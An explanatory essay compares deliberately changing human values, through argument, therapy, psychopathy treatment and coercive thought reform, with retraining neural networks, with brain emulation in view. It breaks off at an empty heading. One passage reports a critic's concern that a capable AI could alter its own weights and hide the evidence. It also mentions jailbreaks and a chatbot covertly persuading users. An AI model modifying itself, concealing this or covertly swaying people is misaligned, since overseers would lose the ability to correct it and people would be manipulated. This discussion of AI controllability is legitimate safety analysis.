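# Deliberately changing a human mind's values compared with retraining a neural network

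## What counts as changing a mind's values, and why it matters for brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the structure and activity of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If someone does, and the emulated person turns out to be vindictive or to care nothing for strangers, the people running the emulation will have to work out whether they can correct those values, and how. Developers already face a version of this problem with language models, the neural networks behind AI assistants, and they routinely deal with it by training the model further until it behaves differently. Attempts to change what an adult cares about began much earlier and have been much less successful.

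A brain emulation is software, so anyone with access can copy, pause and inspect it like a neural network, but it is also a human mind, with whatever makes human minds hard to reform. Which similarity matters more depends on why retraining a network works as well as it does, and why arguments, prisons, drugs and electrodes so seldom produce the values their users intended. It also depends on what counts as a change of values, since most ways of making a person behave better do something other than change their values.

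### Values and the things that resemble them

A value is a lasting priority that guides a person's choices across many situations. This definition condenses Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, the most widely used in psychology today. Schwartz's *Understanding values* describes values as beliefs tied to feelings. They concern goals worth pursuing, apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and are ranked by importance. Almost everyone thinks honesty is good and likes having money, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict. So changing someone's values mostly means changing how they rank them, and seldom means adding a wholly new one.

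Suppose a man who steals from shops stops because the shops have installed cameras. He now thinks he is more likely to be caught, but he cares about the same things as before and will probably start again if the cameras break. Or suppose he stops because a doctor has sedated him. He lacks the energy to steal, or to do much else, and his old habits will return when the drug wears off. Now suppose he stops because he has come to know a shopkeeper who lost her business to theft, and other people's losses have begun to matter more to him than the money he could get for the goods. His values have changed, so he doesn't steal even when the cameras are off. He also hands back the extra change a cashier gives him by mistake, and it bothers him when his brother boasts of cheating an insurer.

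Someone watching the shop would see the same thing in all three cases. A value has changed only in the last case, and most of the evidence for that change is outside the shop.

Beliefs, desires and goals are easy to confuse with values. Schwartz calls values beliefs, but they are beliefs about what is important, whereas the man's opinion of the cameras is a belief about how things are. A desire is narrower and shorter-lived than a value. The man may badly want a particular jacket and still leave it on the rack. People can reach a goal, as the man would by returning a wallet, but they cannot reach a value. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces this point to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that a person does not try to arrive at fairness but uses it to guide what he does.

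Personality traits are harder to separate from values, because a trait and a value can share a name. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi, in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, say that traits describe how people tend to feel, think and behave, while values express what motivates them, whether or not they act on it. For example, a creative person does creative things, while someone who values creativity thinks it important but may never create anything. Pooling 60 studies, they found consistent but generally not large links between traits and values, with weaker links for the more emotional traits. This gives some reason to doubt that steadying a person's emotions will change his priorities much. Steinert adds a test, which is whether people would offer the trait or value as a justification. People do justify their actions by their values, but nobody justifies a theft by saying "I'm impulsive",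 though that may explain it.

The borders are not perfectly sharp. Parks-Leduc and colleagues point out that a value that leads to the same behavior often enough becomes a trait, since a trait is partly a summary of repeated behavior. Still, the man deterred by cameras is clearly more likely to steal from an unwatched shop than the man who cares about shopkeepers.

### Emulations and language models as carriers of human values

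*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, and a simulation as a model that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and repeat their views. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something, while an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. Much the same should hold for values. The diary model would have the diarist's stated opinions about theft, but might not have whatever kept the diarist from stealing. Human emulation remains distant, since as of 2025 complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit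 flies.

Emulation appeals for AI safety because the values would be copied along with the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that a system modelled on a human brain may be more likely to have human-like values and ways of deciding, and that if it fails, it may fail in ways people recognise. They also raise the objection that copying a brain copies its faults. Choosing an exemplary person (they suggest Gandhi) does not solve the problem, because the copy may get some physical detail wrong, or it may have different experiences from the original and turn out differently, as identical twins do.

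Similar worries come up in *A world of competing human emulations*, an online discussion of uploading people as a route to safe AI. One participant objects that some people are so at odds with the rest of humanity that a flawless copy of them would be as dangerous as a hostile machine. The plan's proposer answers that one would emulate many people, and the others would band together to enforce norms on the bad ones, as happens now. Another participant worries that, because people's values shift over ten years, a copy that runs much faster than its original could soon have values the original would not share. The proposer says that people usually endorse the way their values have changed. The reply is that this is unsurprising, since they are judging by their new values.

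Relying on numbers may be a good way to police a flawed emulation, but it leaves open whether anyone could correct the emulation. If the argument about speed is right, an emulation could need correcting even if the person was well chosen and the scan was perfect.

A language model gets its human values, so far as it has any, from text. Developers train a neural network to predict writing, much of it by people, and then train it further to act as an assistant. What it learns is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Human writing is full of praise, blame, excuses and advice, so a network that predicts it well has to learn a good deal about what people care about. By 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already giving answers to moral questions that looked much like people's. But a network can predict what people value without sharing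 those values, and a good predictor can write a thief's lines as fluently as a shopkeeper's. The definition of a value carries over to such a system if it is applied to conduct, meaning which of two conflicting considerations wins across many different situations. Schwartz's point about feeling may or may not carry over, but the comparison does not depend on it.

### Three ways to influence a mind

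The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AIs will probably be much easier to control than people. Pope grouped methods of control by what they act on. Some control what a mind is shown, which Pope calls prompting. With people, this includes arguments, threats, offers of trade and appeals to emotion. Others act on how the mind learns, as parents, schools and propagandists try to do. The rest interfere directly with its thinking, which with people rarely goes beyond something like getting someone drunk to make them agreeable.

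Pope holds that each of these is stronger on an AI:

- Developers control everything the AI perceives. They can try one prompt after another without the AI knowing about the earlier attempts, and can often use its internal workings to search for the wording that moves it most. Lying to it or threatening it carries none of the usual consequences.
- They choose all the training data and decide exactly what to reward, then test the result in millions of situations. The brain's own learning objectives are a tangle of predicting the senses and stimulating reward circuits, and a teacher controls only a small part of what a pupil experiences.
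- They may alter the AI's internal activity as they please. An employer who put electrodes into the reward centres of an employee's brain to make them more devoted to the job would go to prison, and the equivalent on an AI is ordinary research.

Pope also thinks research moves faster on AIs than on people, mainly because a researcher can restore an AI to its exact earlier state after an experiment and try something else. No one can do that with a person, who remembers the first treatment and may resent it. AIs are also cheap to experiment on, and a correction that works on one copy works on all of them. A $50 million process would therefore be worth its price for a model with any number of copies, but not for a single person.

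Pope's subject is control, however, and some of these methods are more like the camera than the change of heart. Pope denies that jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get round a developer's training, make AIs uncontrollable, because whoever acted on the model last still controls it. That is a fair answer about control, but it is less reassuring about values, because a priority that gives way to the latest prompt is hardly a lasting one. A critic raised a different problem, that an AI as capable as a person could use the same methods on itself, changing its own weights and hiding the evidence. Pope agreed that AIs will be better than people at controlling themselves.

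Pope's advantages also have different sources, so they may not all apply to emulated minds. Any mind that runs as software can be copied or restored to a saved state, and everything it perceives can be controlled, so all of this could be done to an emulated thief. Researchers can experiment freely on AIs because AIs have no rights, but an emulated person might well have some. Engineers can choose an AI's learning objective because they designed its learning process, but nobody designed the process by which a brain learns.

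### Five requirements

To change a mind's values on purpose, a method would need a measurable target, access to the mechanism behind those values, and a signal that gives the direction of each adjustment. The change would also have to last and do little damage to the rest of the mind.

Nobody can tell whether a method has changed someone's values unless those values can be measured. Researchers usually measure people's values with a questionnaire. *Basic Values, Career Orientations, and Career Anchors* (Abessolo, Rossier and Hirschi, 2017) used a standard one, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 238 employees in Switzerland. It has 51 short statements about an imagined person, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to him/her". Respondents mark how well each statement fits them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). But the thief under the cameras can mark a 6 as easily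 as the man who has come to care. Better evidence would come from what each does in many settings when he thinks nobody is watching, but researchers can seldom collect much of it.

Access to the mechanism means being able to reach and alter whatever in the mind produces the value. An argument reaches it, if at all, through what the person hears. A sedative reaches most of the brain at once. The developer of a neural network can read and overwrite every weight, but may not know what each one does.

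The need to know which way to adjust each connection is easier to overlook. Suppose a surgeon could strengthen or weaken any connection in the thief's brain. After each new theft, the surgeon would know that something was still wrong, but not which of roughly 100 trillion connections to adjust, or which way. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates, for all the weights at once, which way to adjust each one.

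Evidence that a change in values lasts depends partly on how long researchers keep checking. Steinert reports that priming, or bringing an idea to mind without the person noticing, makes a value seem more important for a short while and probably does no more. Finnish students briefly gave more weight to security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In another experiment, people who talked themselves into giving more weight to the welfare of those around them still did so up to a month later. That is a respectable result in psychology, but a month is very short compared with how long a reformed person's new values are meant to last.

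The sedated man shows why damage counts, since he stops stealing because he has stopped doing nearly everything. But some side effects are not damage. Steinert describes repeated findings that when one value becomes more important to a person, compatible values do too, and opposed values become less important. For example, a person who comes to care more about security will tend to care more about tradition and less about pleasure. Anyone who corrects one value should therefore expect some others to change, and will have to decide beforehand how much change is acceptable.

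### How to read an effect size

Most studies of change in people report an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, illustrates effect size with an experiment on 38 children who heard a story and answered 20 questions about it, half at 9 a.m. and half at 3 p.m. The morning group averaged 15.2 correct answers and the afternoon group 17.9. Dividing the difference of 2.7 by the standard deviation of 3.3 gives an effect size of about 0.8. With so few children, the margin of error was wide, from 0.14 to 1.46.

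By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.5 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the untreated group to about the 69th. A randomly chosen treated person will then score higher than a randomly chosen untreated person 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent if the treatment did nothing. For 0.2 the figures are the 58th percentile and 56 percent, and for 0.8 they are the 79th and 71 percent. These conversions assume that scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Coe also relays a warning that the labels mean little by themselves, since a small effect can be worth having if it costs almost nothing.

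Studies of language models more often report rates, such as the share of test questions that draw a harmful answer, which can't be converted exactly into effect sizes. An average effect is also of limited use to someone trying to correct one particular mind. An effect of 0.5 could mean that everybody changed a little, or that a few people changed a great deal and the rest not at all. A flawed mind is also unlikely to start from the average. If a man cares less about other people than 95 percent of the population do, a treatment that moves him by 0.5 would raise him from the 5th percentile to about the 13th. Bringing him up to the average would take an effect of about 1.6, twice what is conventionally called large.

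## Argument, teaching and psychotherapy

Most attempts to improve people's values have consisted of talking to them, as parents, preachers, teachers and therapists do. Psychologists have spent decades measuring the effects. Most of the recent measurements use Schwartz's map of human values, and the results are hard to understand without it.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, lists ten values that people in all cultures recognise. He arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring values share a motive and values on opposite sides compete. Nine of them fall into four groups:

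| Group | Values | What a person who ranks them high cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | the welfare of people close to them; the welfare of everyone, and of nature |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | status and control over people and resources; success by society's standards |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | thinking and acting independently; novelty and excitement |
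| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | safety and stability; not upsetting others or breaking rules; inherited customs |

The tenth, hedonism, is the pursuit of pleasure for oneself, and it sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

In Schwartz's model of human values, self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. They are opposites because acting on one often gets in the way of acting on the other. For example, someone who spends an evening getting ahead at work can't spend it helping a friend move house. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from 67 countries. People differ greatly in which values they rank highly, but much the same values compete nearly everywhere.

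*The Structure of Value Change* reports four long-term studies in which the linked changes mentioned earlier followed this layout. Researchers can use this pattern to check any claimed change. If a man has really come to care more about strangers, he should also have lost some interest in status and control.

Besides the portrait questionnaire, researchers often use the Schwartz Value Survey, in which respondents rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Since almost everyone rates almost every value as at least somewhat important, researchers often subtract each person's average rating to show which values that person ranks above or below the rest. Another method is to make people choose between values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), participants picked the most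 and least important value in each of 21 sets of five. This makes it harder for people to claim to value everything, but it doesn't make it harder for them to lie about which values matter most to them.

### How much adult values move without help

People's values change somewhat even without treatment, so a treatment has to produce more change than would have happened without it. Researchers usually describe stability with a correlation. If people are ranked by how much they care about a value, the correlation is 1 when everyone keeps the same rank over time and 0 when the later ranking is unrelated to the earlier one.

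Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The correlation between the first survey and the last averaged 0.44, but it had already fallen to 0.53 after one year. People are unlikely to have changed their values greatly in the first year and then barely at all over the next eleven, so much of the early drop is probably noise in the questionnaire, and real change seems to be slow. Change was greatest among the youngest adults. The correlation between each person's own ranking of values at the start and at the end averaged 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials.

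Other studies agree that values settle with age. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 Italians in their twenties three times, four years apart. Stability rose from 0.69 over the first four years to 0.77 over the next four. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German surveys, lasting 18 and 26 years, and found that values keep changing until about age 40. On average, self-transcendence and conservation became more important and self-enhancement less so, which suggests that a selfish 25-year-old may become slightly less selfish without any intervention.

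These averages obscure differences between people. Lake and colleagues surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that most values were much more stable in the people who cared most about them. For power over resources, the correlation between the two surveys was 0.92 among people near the top of the range of importance and 0.25 among those near the bottom. Caring for those close to one was an exception, with a stability of 0.50 at both ends. Lake and colleagues expect strongly held values to resist deliberate change as well, though they did not test this. If they are right, a ruthless man's lack of concern for others may be easier to change than his desire for wealth and control, but he would need to change both because concern for others competes with that desire.

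### What the pooled studies show

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies that measured values before and after a war, a degree, a move abroad, a deliberate attempt to change values, or just a period of time. The overall effect was small, at 0.328. Results differed enormously between studies, and about 98 percent of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Pop and David accept that this is too much for the overall average to mean anything, so they broke the results down by cause and by group of values.

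| What happened | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate intervention | 0.507 (6 samples) | 0.503 (3 samples) | not reported |
| Passing of time | 0.372 (8) | 0.284 (7) | 0.456 (7) |
| Education | 0.312 (11) | 0.285 (11) | 0.322 (9) |
| Regional economic upheaval | 0.200 (2) | 0.373 (2) | 0.790 (2) |
| War or terrorism | not reported | not reported | 0.936 (3) |

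Self-transcendence values, which a reformer would usually want to strengthen, changed more with deliberate interventions than with time alone. But the margins of error overlap so much (0.28 to 0.74 for interventions, 0.25 to 0.49 for time alone) that the data do not show that trying to change people's concern for others works better than leaving them alone.

Some of these interventions took only half an hour, so several years' worth of change would be impressive if it were the same kind of change that happens over time. The data can't show whether it is, because they are self-reports, and people who have just done an exercise on kindness may rate kindness higher for a while without becoming any kinder. Pop and David call for follow-ups to see how long values keep their new order.

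It is also unclear which way people moved. Pop and David tested whether values changed, without predicting a direction. Every effect they report is positive, even for values on opposite sides of the circle. For example, they report a positive effect of time on self-enhancement, although the German surveys found that self-enhancement falls with age. It seems safer to read these numbers as amounts of movement than as gains. Even if 0.5 were a gain, it would leave a very callous person well below average.

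War, terrorism and economic upheaval had the biggest effects, changing how much people value security, conformity and tradition. Nobody could use such events as a treatment, and it isn't clear that fear makes people kinder.

Education changed no group of values more than time did, and students get older while they study, so some of education's effect may be due to time. Teaching can also move values in a direction few teachers would say they want. Bardi and Goodwin's *The Dual Route to Value Change* cites two studies in which business students came to care more about self-enhancement and less about other people during their MBAs. It also describes employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work, and who valued self-direction more ten years later. Perhaps people learn a value better by acting on it for years than by taking a course about it.

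### How psychologists try to change a value

The best-known technique is self-confrontation, which the American psychologist Milton Rokeach developed in the 1960s. As Bardi and Goodwin describe it, people first rank their values. The experimenter then interprets the ranking unfavourably, for instance by saying that it seems selfish. Most people don't think of themselves as selfish, so they become dissatisfied with themselves, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the ranking. The technique worked about equally well whether or not people accepted the interpretation. Rokeach followed some students for more than a year and reported that their rankings stayed changed. They were also more likely than other students to answer a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

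Later researchers have mostly been less patient. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments, most of them on university students. The methods varied a good deal:

- Maio and colleagues showed students a fictitious ranking by their peers, with one group of values at the top. The students compared it with their own ranking, read an essay in favour of those values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. The promoted values rose and the opposite ones fell, as the circle predicts.
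- Arieli and colleagues spent half an hour persuading students to care more about others. The students read evidence that helping is good for the helper and commoner than people think, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to convince someone else.
- Maio and Olson simply had students list their reasons for thinking that values such as helpfulness mattered or didn't. That was enough to shift their ratings.
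- Joireman and Duell had people think about their own death. Self-interested participants then gave more weight to other people's welfare, but not if they had just read about an admired student who pursued his own goals. In that case they gave it less.

Effects were usually small to medium. Arieli and colleagues found an effect of 0.53 on the importance of self-transcendence and, in a separate experiment, 0.64 on helpful behavior, which is better evidence than a rating. They still found an effect of 0.43 after four weeks, though with only 58 students the margin of error was wide. The only other follow-up in the review came from Hirose in Japan, who had people imagine how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at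 the time, which emphasized justice and order, helped sustain the last two. They also warn that failed experiments often go unpublished.

The largest effects in the review came from a simulated space mission that sealed four volunteers in a small habitat for 180 days. Their concern for one another rose sharply, while their concern for people in general and for nature fell. This is weak evidence, because the study had only four people and no comparison group, but it fits the idea that controlling someone's whole environment, as captors have tried to do with prisoners, changes their values more than talking to them does.

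Bardi and Goodwin give a plausible explanation of why the effect of a single lesson seldom lasts. A person's main values influence what he notices and remembers, and he forgets or reinterprets events that don't fit them. A challenge may change his values for an afternoon, but the old ones soon return. A lasting change usually requires many challenges in the same direction, or one that makes him think hard about how the new value applies to the rest of his life.

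Argument is also weaker against values that a person has reasons for. Maio and Olson's exercise worked because many people hold their values as truisms, so obviously good that they have never needed reasons for them. People who did have reasons could answer the challenge, and their values did not change. Bardi and Goodwin expect direct persuasion to work best on values that a person has no firm view about or already thinks fairly important. Argument may therefore make a decent person a bit more decent, but it is much less likely to reform a vindictive man who has spent years working out why his enemies deserve what they get.

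### Therapy changes traits, which are not values

Psychotherapy has a better record, at least at what it usually tries to do. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) pooled 207 studies, mostly of therapy but some of drugs. Personality traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion, and the type of therapy made little difference. According to a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017), about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by half as much as it normally rises over an adult lifetime. About 50 of the studies checked on people well after treatment ended, and the changes seemed to have lasted.

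This is a real and fairly durable change in adult personality. But someone who becomes calmer may still want exactly the same things, and be better at getting them. Some psychologists regard values as little more than surface expressions of traits. Lake and colleagues have evidence against this, since traits in their survey were about equally stable however strong they were, whereas most values were more stable the more people cared about them.

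Another difference is that someone who sees a therapist about panic attacks wants to be rid of them and will practise between sessions, whereas people are generally satisfied with their values and have no wish to replace them, as Russo and colleagues point out. This is almost inherent in having values, since people judge a proposed change by the priorities they already have. Wanting to change may help explain why Roberts and colleagues found the largest changes in patients with anxiety disorders and the smallest in patients with drug or alcohol problems, who are often unsure about quitting, but their review did not test that explanation.

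### Psychopathy, where concern for others is missing

Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, deceit and impulsive rule-breaking, with little remorse. Clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, scoring a person from an interview and case files. Psychopathy is the hardest test for talking treatments because patients lack the concern for others that a therapist would normally appeal to.

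The most famous attempt took place at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. It ran a therapeutic community, in which patients lived together and did most of the work of treating one another. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years there with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and offence. Over roughly ten years, the men committed new violent offences at these rates:

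| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 77% | 55% |
| Other offenders | 22% | 39% |

The programme seems to have helped the ordinary offenders and made the psychopaths more dangerous. Rice and colleagues suggested that both groups learned to read other people's feelings and talk about their own, and that the psychopaths used these skills to manipulate people. If so, the therapy taught the psychopaths what other people care about without making them care about it.

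One unusual programme may be too little evidence that psychopathic patients are untreatable. Attendance was compulsory, professional staff did little of the therapy, and some patients took LSD as part of it. The men were also not randomly assigned to treatment. *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder*, a 2010 paper, argues more broadly that the evidence for untreatability is thin. Much of it shows only that psychopathic patients do worse than others. Patients with severe forms of most illnesses also do worse, but that does not mean they are untreatable.

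Later results are more encouraging. *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Violence* (2002) found that, among psychiatric patients living in the community who had strong psychopathic traits, those who attended at least seven sessions in ten weeks were about a third as likely to be violent over the next ten weeks as those who attended fewer. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but the patients who attended more may have been less prone to violence for reasons that weren't recorded. At the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin, staff treat violent teenagers intensively and reward good conduct daily. *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell et al., 2006) compared 56 of its patients with 85 similar boys in ordinary juvenile institutions. Over two years, the boys from ordinary institutions were more than twice as likely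 to commit a violent offence.

Reviewers still disagree about how well treatment works for adults with psychopathy. *The 'antisocial' person*, a 2010 review, gives an optimistic assessment, largely because Salekin and colleagues had pooled 42 treatment studies and found benefits. But those studies defined psychopathy differently, and many had no comparison group. *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, a 2019 analysis of male offenders, describes the usual treatments as relatively ineffective. Its explanation is that men who score high on the callous, unemotional side of psychopathy respond weakly to threats, so they may be unable to learn from punishment. Training aimed at such specific deficits has had promising early results.

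The most recent of these reviews, *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026), distinguishes between methods that stop psychopathic traits from developing and methods that limit the harm done by people who already have them. The preventive methods are mainly for children: warmer parenting, training in recognising emotions, and rewards for kindness. This division is sensible, but it leaves adults' values largely unchanged. Drug treatment of offenders often also aims only to limit harm.

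Lower reoffending is valuable whatever causes it. A man who has learned that he loses privileges when he is violent is safer to live near, but he is more like the shoplifter deterred by cameras than the one who came to care about shopkeepers. None of these reoffending figures show whether offenders came to care about other people or only learned to avoid punishment.

### AI persuaders

Human persuaders may not be very good at changing people's minds. AI systems now offer a way to test this, because they can argue with thousands of people without tiring or running out of facts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

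*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For some of them, a chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

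A shift of 21 points after one open conversation is large, and it counts against the idea that adults don't respond to argument. The covert chatbot's shift of 1 point suggests that slipping in an occasional argument over many weeks achieves little, even for a very capable persuader. The difference doesn't prove that openness made the conversation more effective, because the open conversation was devoted to the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up.

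A person's opinion on a policy can change without any change in their values. Suppose a woman opposes a higher minimum wage because she thinks it will put poor people out of work. A chatbot shows her evidence that it won't, and she changes her mind. She cares about the poor as much as before, and the evidence persuaded her because she cared. Donations are closer to a test of values because they cost the donor money, but a good canvasser mostly finds people who already care about a cause and gives them a reason to act today.

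If her values had shifted, she would also judge taxes, her employer and her neighbours differently, and rate the competing values lower. These changes would still be there months later, after she had forgotten the conversation. A 21-point change on one policy could occur with or without them.

An AI could argue about the value itself. That might be easier in some ways, because people get more practice at defending their opinions than their values. In one of the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, Blankenship and Wegener had students read an attack on equality, and the students then rated equality less favourably and with less confidence. They gave those ratings straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted.

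## Coercive persuasion and conversion efforts

In the early 1950s the Chinese Communist government tried to change the convictions of people who, unlike students in a half-hour experiment on values, could not go home. It controlled their food, sleep, company and news. Western journalists called this "brainwashing", while its Chinese name translates as "thought reform". The psychologist Edgar Schein preferred "coercive persuasion", meaning an attempt to change convictions by controlling a person's surroundings, company and treatment.

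### How thought reform worked

The two best-known early accounts of coercive persuasion rest on interviews with people who had been through it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) drew on interviews with 15 American civilians, some three to five years after their ordeal.

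Schein's *Brainwashing* divides the process into two phases, unfreezing and changing. Suppose the police arrested a missionary. They would tell him he was a criminal but not what he had done. He could not send or receive letters, and the only news he saw would be Communist news. This isolation would remove everyone who might confirm his view of himself. Hunger, cold and broken sleep would also wear him down.

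The guards then put him in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and had a duty to help him catch up. They criticised him day and night for weeks or months, and sometimes beat him. If he was in manacles, he needed their help to eat. Their task was to make it impossible for him to keep his old picture of himself. Much of the criticism appealed to values he already held. They would tell him that he was selfish because he took up too much room while sleeping, or remind a priest that his mission had employed Chinese people as servants. This resembles Rokeach's technique of telling students that their values looked selfish, although the students heard it only once.

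Next he had to confess, which meant coming to see things he had really done as crimes rather than inventing new ones. For example, a letter home about a trip through farmland became economic intelligence for the enemy. To write such a confession he had to apply Communist standards to his own life, and he might rewrite it half a dozen times before the judges were satisfied. As he began to make progress, the cellmates who had tormented him became friendly, and after months of rejection this probably mattered more to him than extra food.

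In the prisoner-of-war camps, the Chinese relied more on small rewards for small concessions. A cooperative man got cigarettes or fresh fruit. The camp newspapers gave food as prizes for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Each concession was useful as propaganda and made other prisoners trust the man less, which left him more dependent on his captors.

The CIA's *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* reports no evidence that scientists of any kind played a significant part in designing these methods. Party officials and police developed them by trial and error over decades.

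### American prisoners in Korea

Several thousand United Nations soldiers went through a milder version of thought reform during the Korean War. Estimates of how many captured Americans collaborated run from 10 to 70 percent, depending on the definition. Schein considers these figures nearly meaningless, since the men often could not tell what would count as collaboration. Some signed peace petitions or made radio broadcasts, and some airmen confessed to germ warfare. More than 40 percent of the prisoners had died in their first six months of captivity, so the survivors had strong reasons to cooperate.

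Hardly any American prisoners in the Korean War became Communists. About 4,400 came home and 21 refused to, or roughly one in 200. Even those 21 are doubtful converts. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and had reason to fear going back, and Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he wanted to escape racial segregation. The first three returned to the United States in 1955, and most of the others eventually left China too.

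Lifton found that the returning soldiers' thinking soon went back to normal. In 1956 the US Army reported that it could not find one conclusively documented case of brainwashing among them. The interviews with these soldiers may have missed Communist sympathies, because admitting to them in the America of 1953 would have been unwise. But if many men had hidden such sympathies, some sign should have appeared over the following decades.

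The camps were much better at controlling prisoners than at converting them. The Chinese separated officers from their men, removed anyone who began to lead, and used so many informers that prisoners stopped confiding in one another. Many prisoners came home emotionally withdrawn, and some took months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. Qu (2023), in *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, argues that by 1951 both the Chinese and American camp authorities had realised that indoctrination was futile and turned to other ways of keeping order.

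### Prisoners who did seem to convert

The civilians imprisoned in China are the best evidence that coercion can change values. A few of them crossed into Hong Kong and told reporters that they had been spies, that they deserved prison and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. According to Schein and colleagues, there was no evidence that any had been spies, and their treatment had been brutal.

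Schein estimates that perhaps 50 Westerners received the full treatment, and he describes lasting conversion as rare. Several apparent converts later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, and several others wavered between the two sides. Several more kept their new convictions. They still believed that they had been guilty and that they had to live by what they had learned, even if it made them unpopular at home.

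The people in these last cases had nothing to gain by acting once they were in the United States, so their change should not be dismissed as pretense. Schein thinks real change needed both an unusually effective prison and a prisoner who was already disposed to change. Some had arrived in China unsure of what they believed. Most of the convictions that lasted were ethical principles that Communism shares with other creeds, such as unselfishness, which a missionary would already have valued. A few people did come to rank their values differently after years of constant attention from all their cellmates, but their captors could not choose which prisoners would change or how.

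The Chinese soldiers captured by the United Nations seem at first to be a much larger exception. By the later part of the war, its camps held about 21,000 of them. More than 14,000 refused to return to Communist China and went to Taiwan, where almost none had ever lived, and only 7,110 went back. The Americans had been running a programme to turn prisoners against Communism, which Chang calls a runaway success in *The Hijacked War*.

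Chang's own evidence suggests that the programme succeeded mainly by putting committed anti-Communists in charge. American, Chinese Communist and Nationalist intelligence each estimated that about 3,000 of them controlled the other prisoners, and some had risked their lives to defect before any American tried to persuade them. They coerced others into anti-Communist activities, and anyone who had taken part then had to fear punishment if he went home, whatever he believed. The totals of men who refused to return don't show how many hated Communism and how many were terrified of other prisoners. However, 440 of the men counted as refusing later asked to go home, 70 of them in the last two days.

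For the rest, the choice was practically irreversible. Going to Taiwan shaped the remainder of a man's life whether or not his values had changed, so the lasting outcome is not evidence that he was converted.

### Recruits who were free to leave

In the 1970s, worried parents and some psychologists used the idea of brainwashing to explain why young people joined new religious movements. The Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, was among the most feared. The sociologist Eileen Barker spent nearly seven years studying it for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), interviewing members, former members and people who had attended its events without joining.

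The church supposedly coerced people into joining at a two-day retreat. Barker found no evidence that it kidnapped attendees, confined them or deprived them of sleep. Fewer than a quarter of them joined for more than a week, and 5 percent were full-time members a year later. Of all the people who had ever visited one of the church's centres, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years.

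These figures rule out an irresistible technique, but the few who stayed may still have changed. Someone who gives up a career and lets a church choose their spouse has probably reordered their priorities. But the church was probably finding people who were already looking for something like it. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower idea of brainwashing, in which it makes leaving very hard for committed members. He argued that too many former members had described such an experience for all of them to be mistaken. Brainwashing in this sense may occur in some groups, although most people who joined the Unification Church left without help.

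### Deradicalisation programmes

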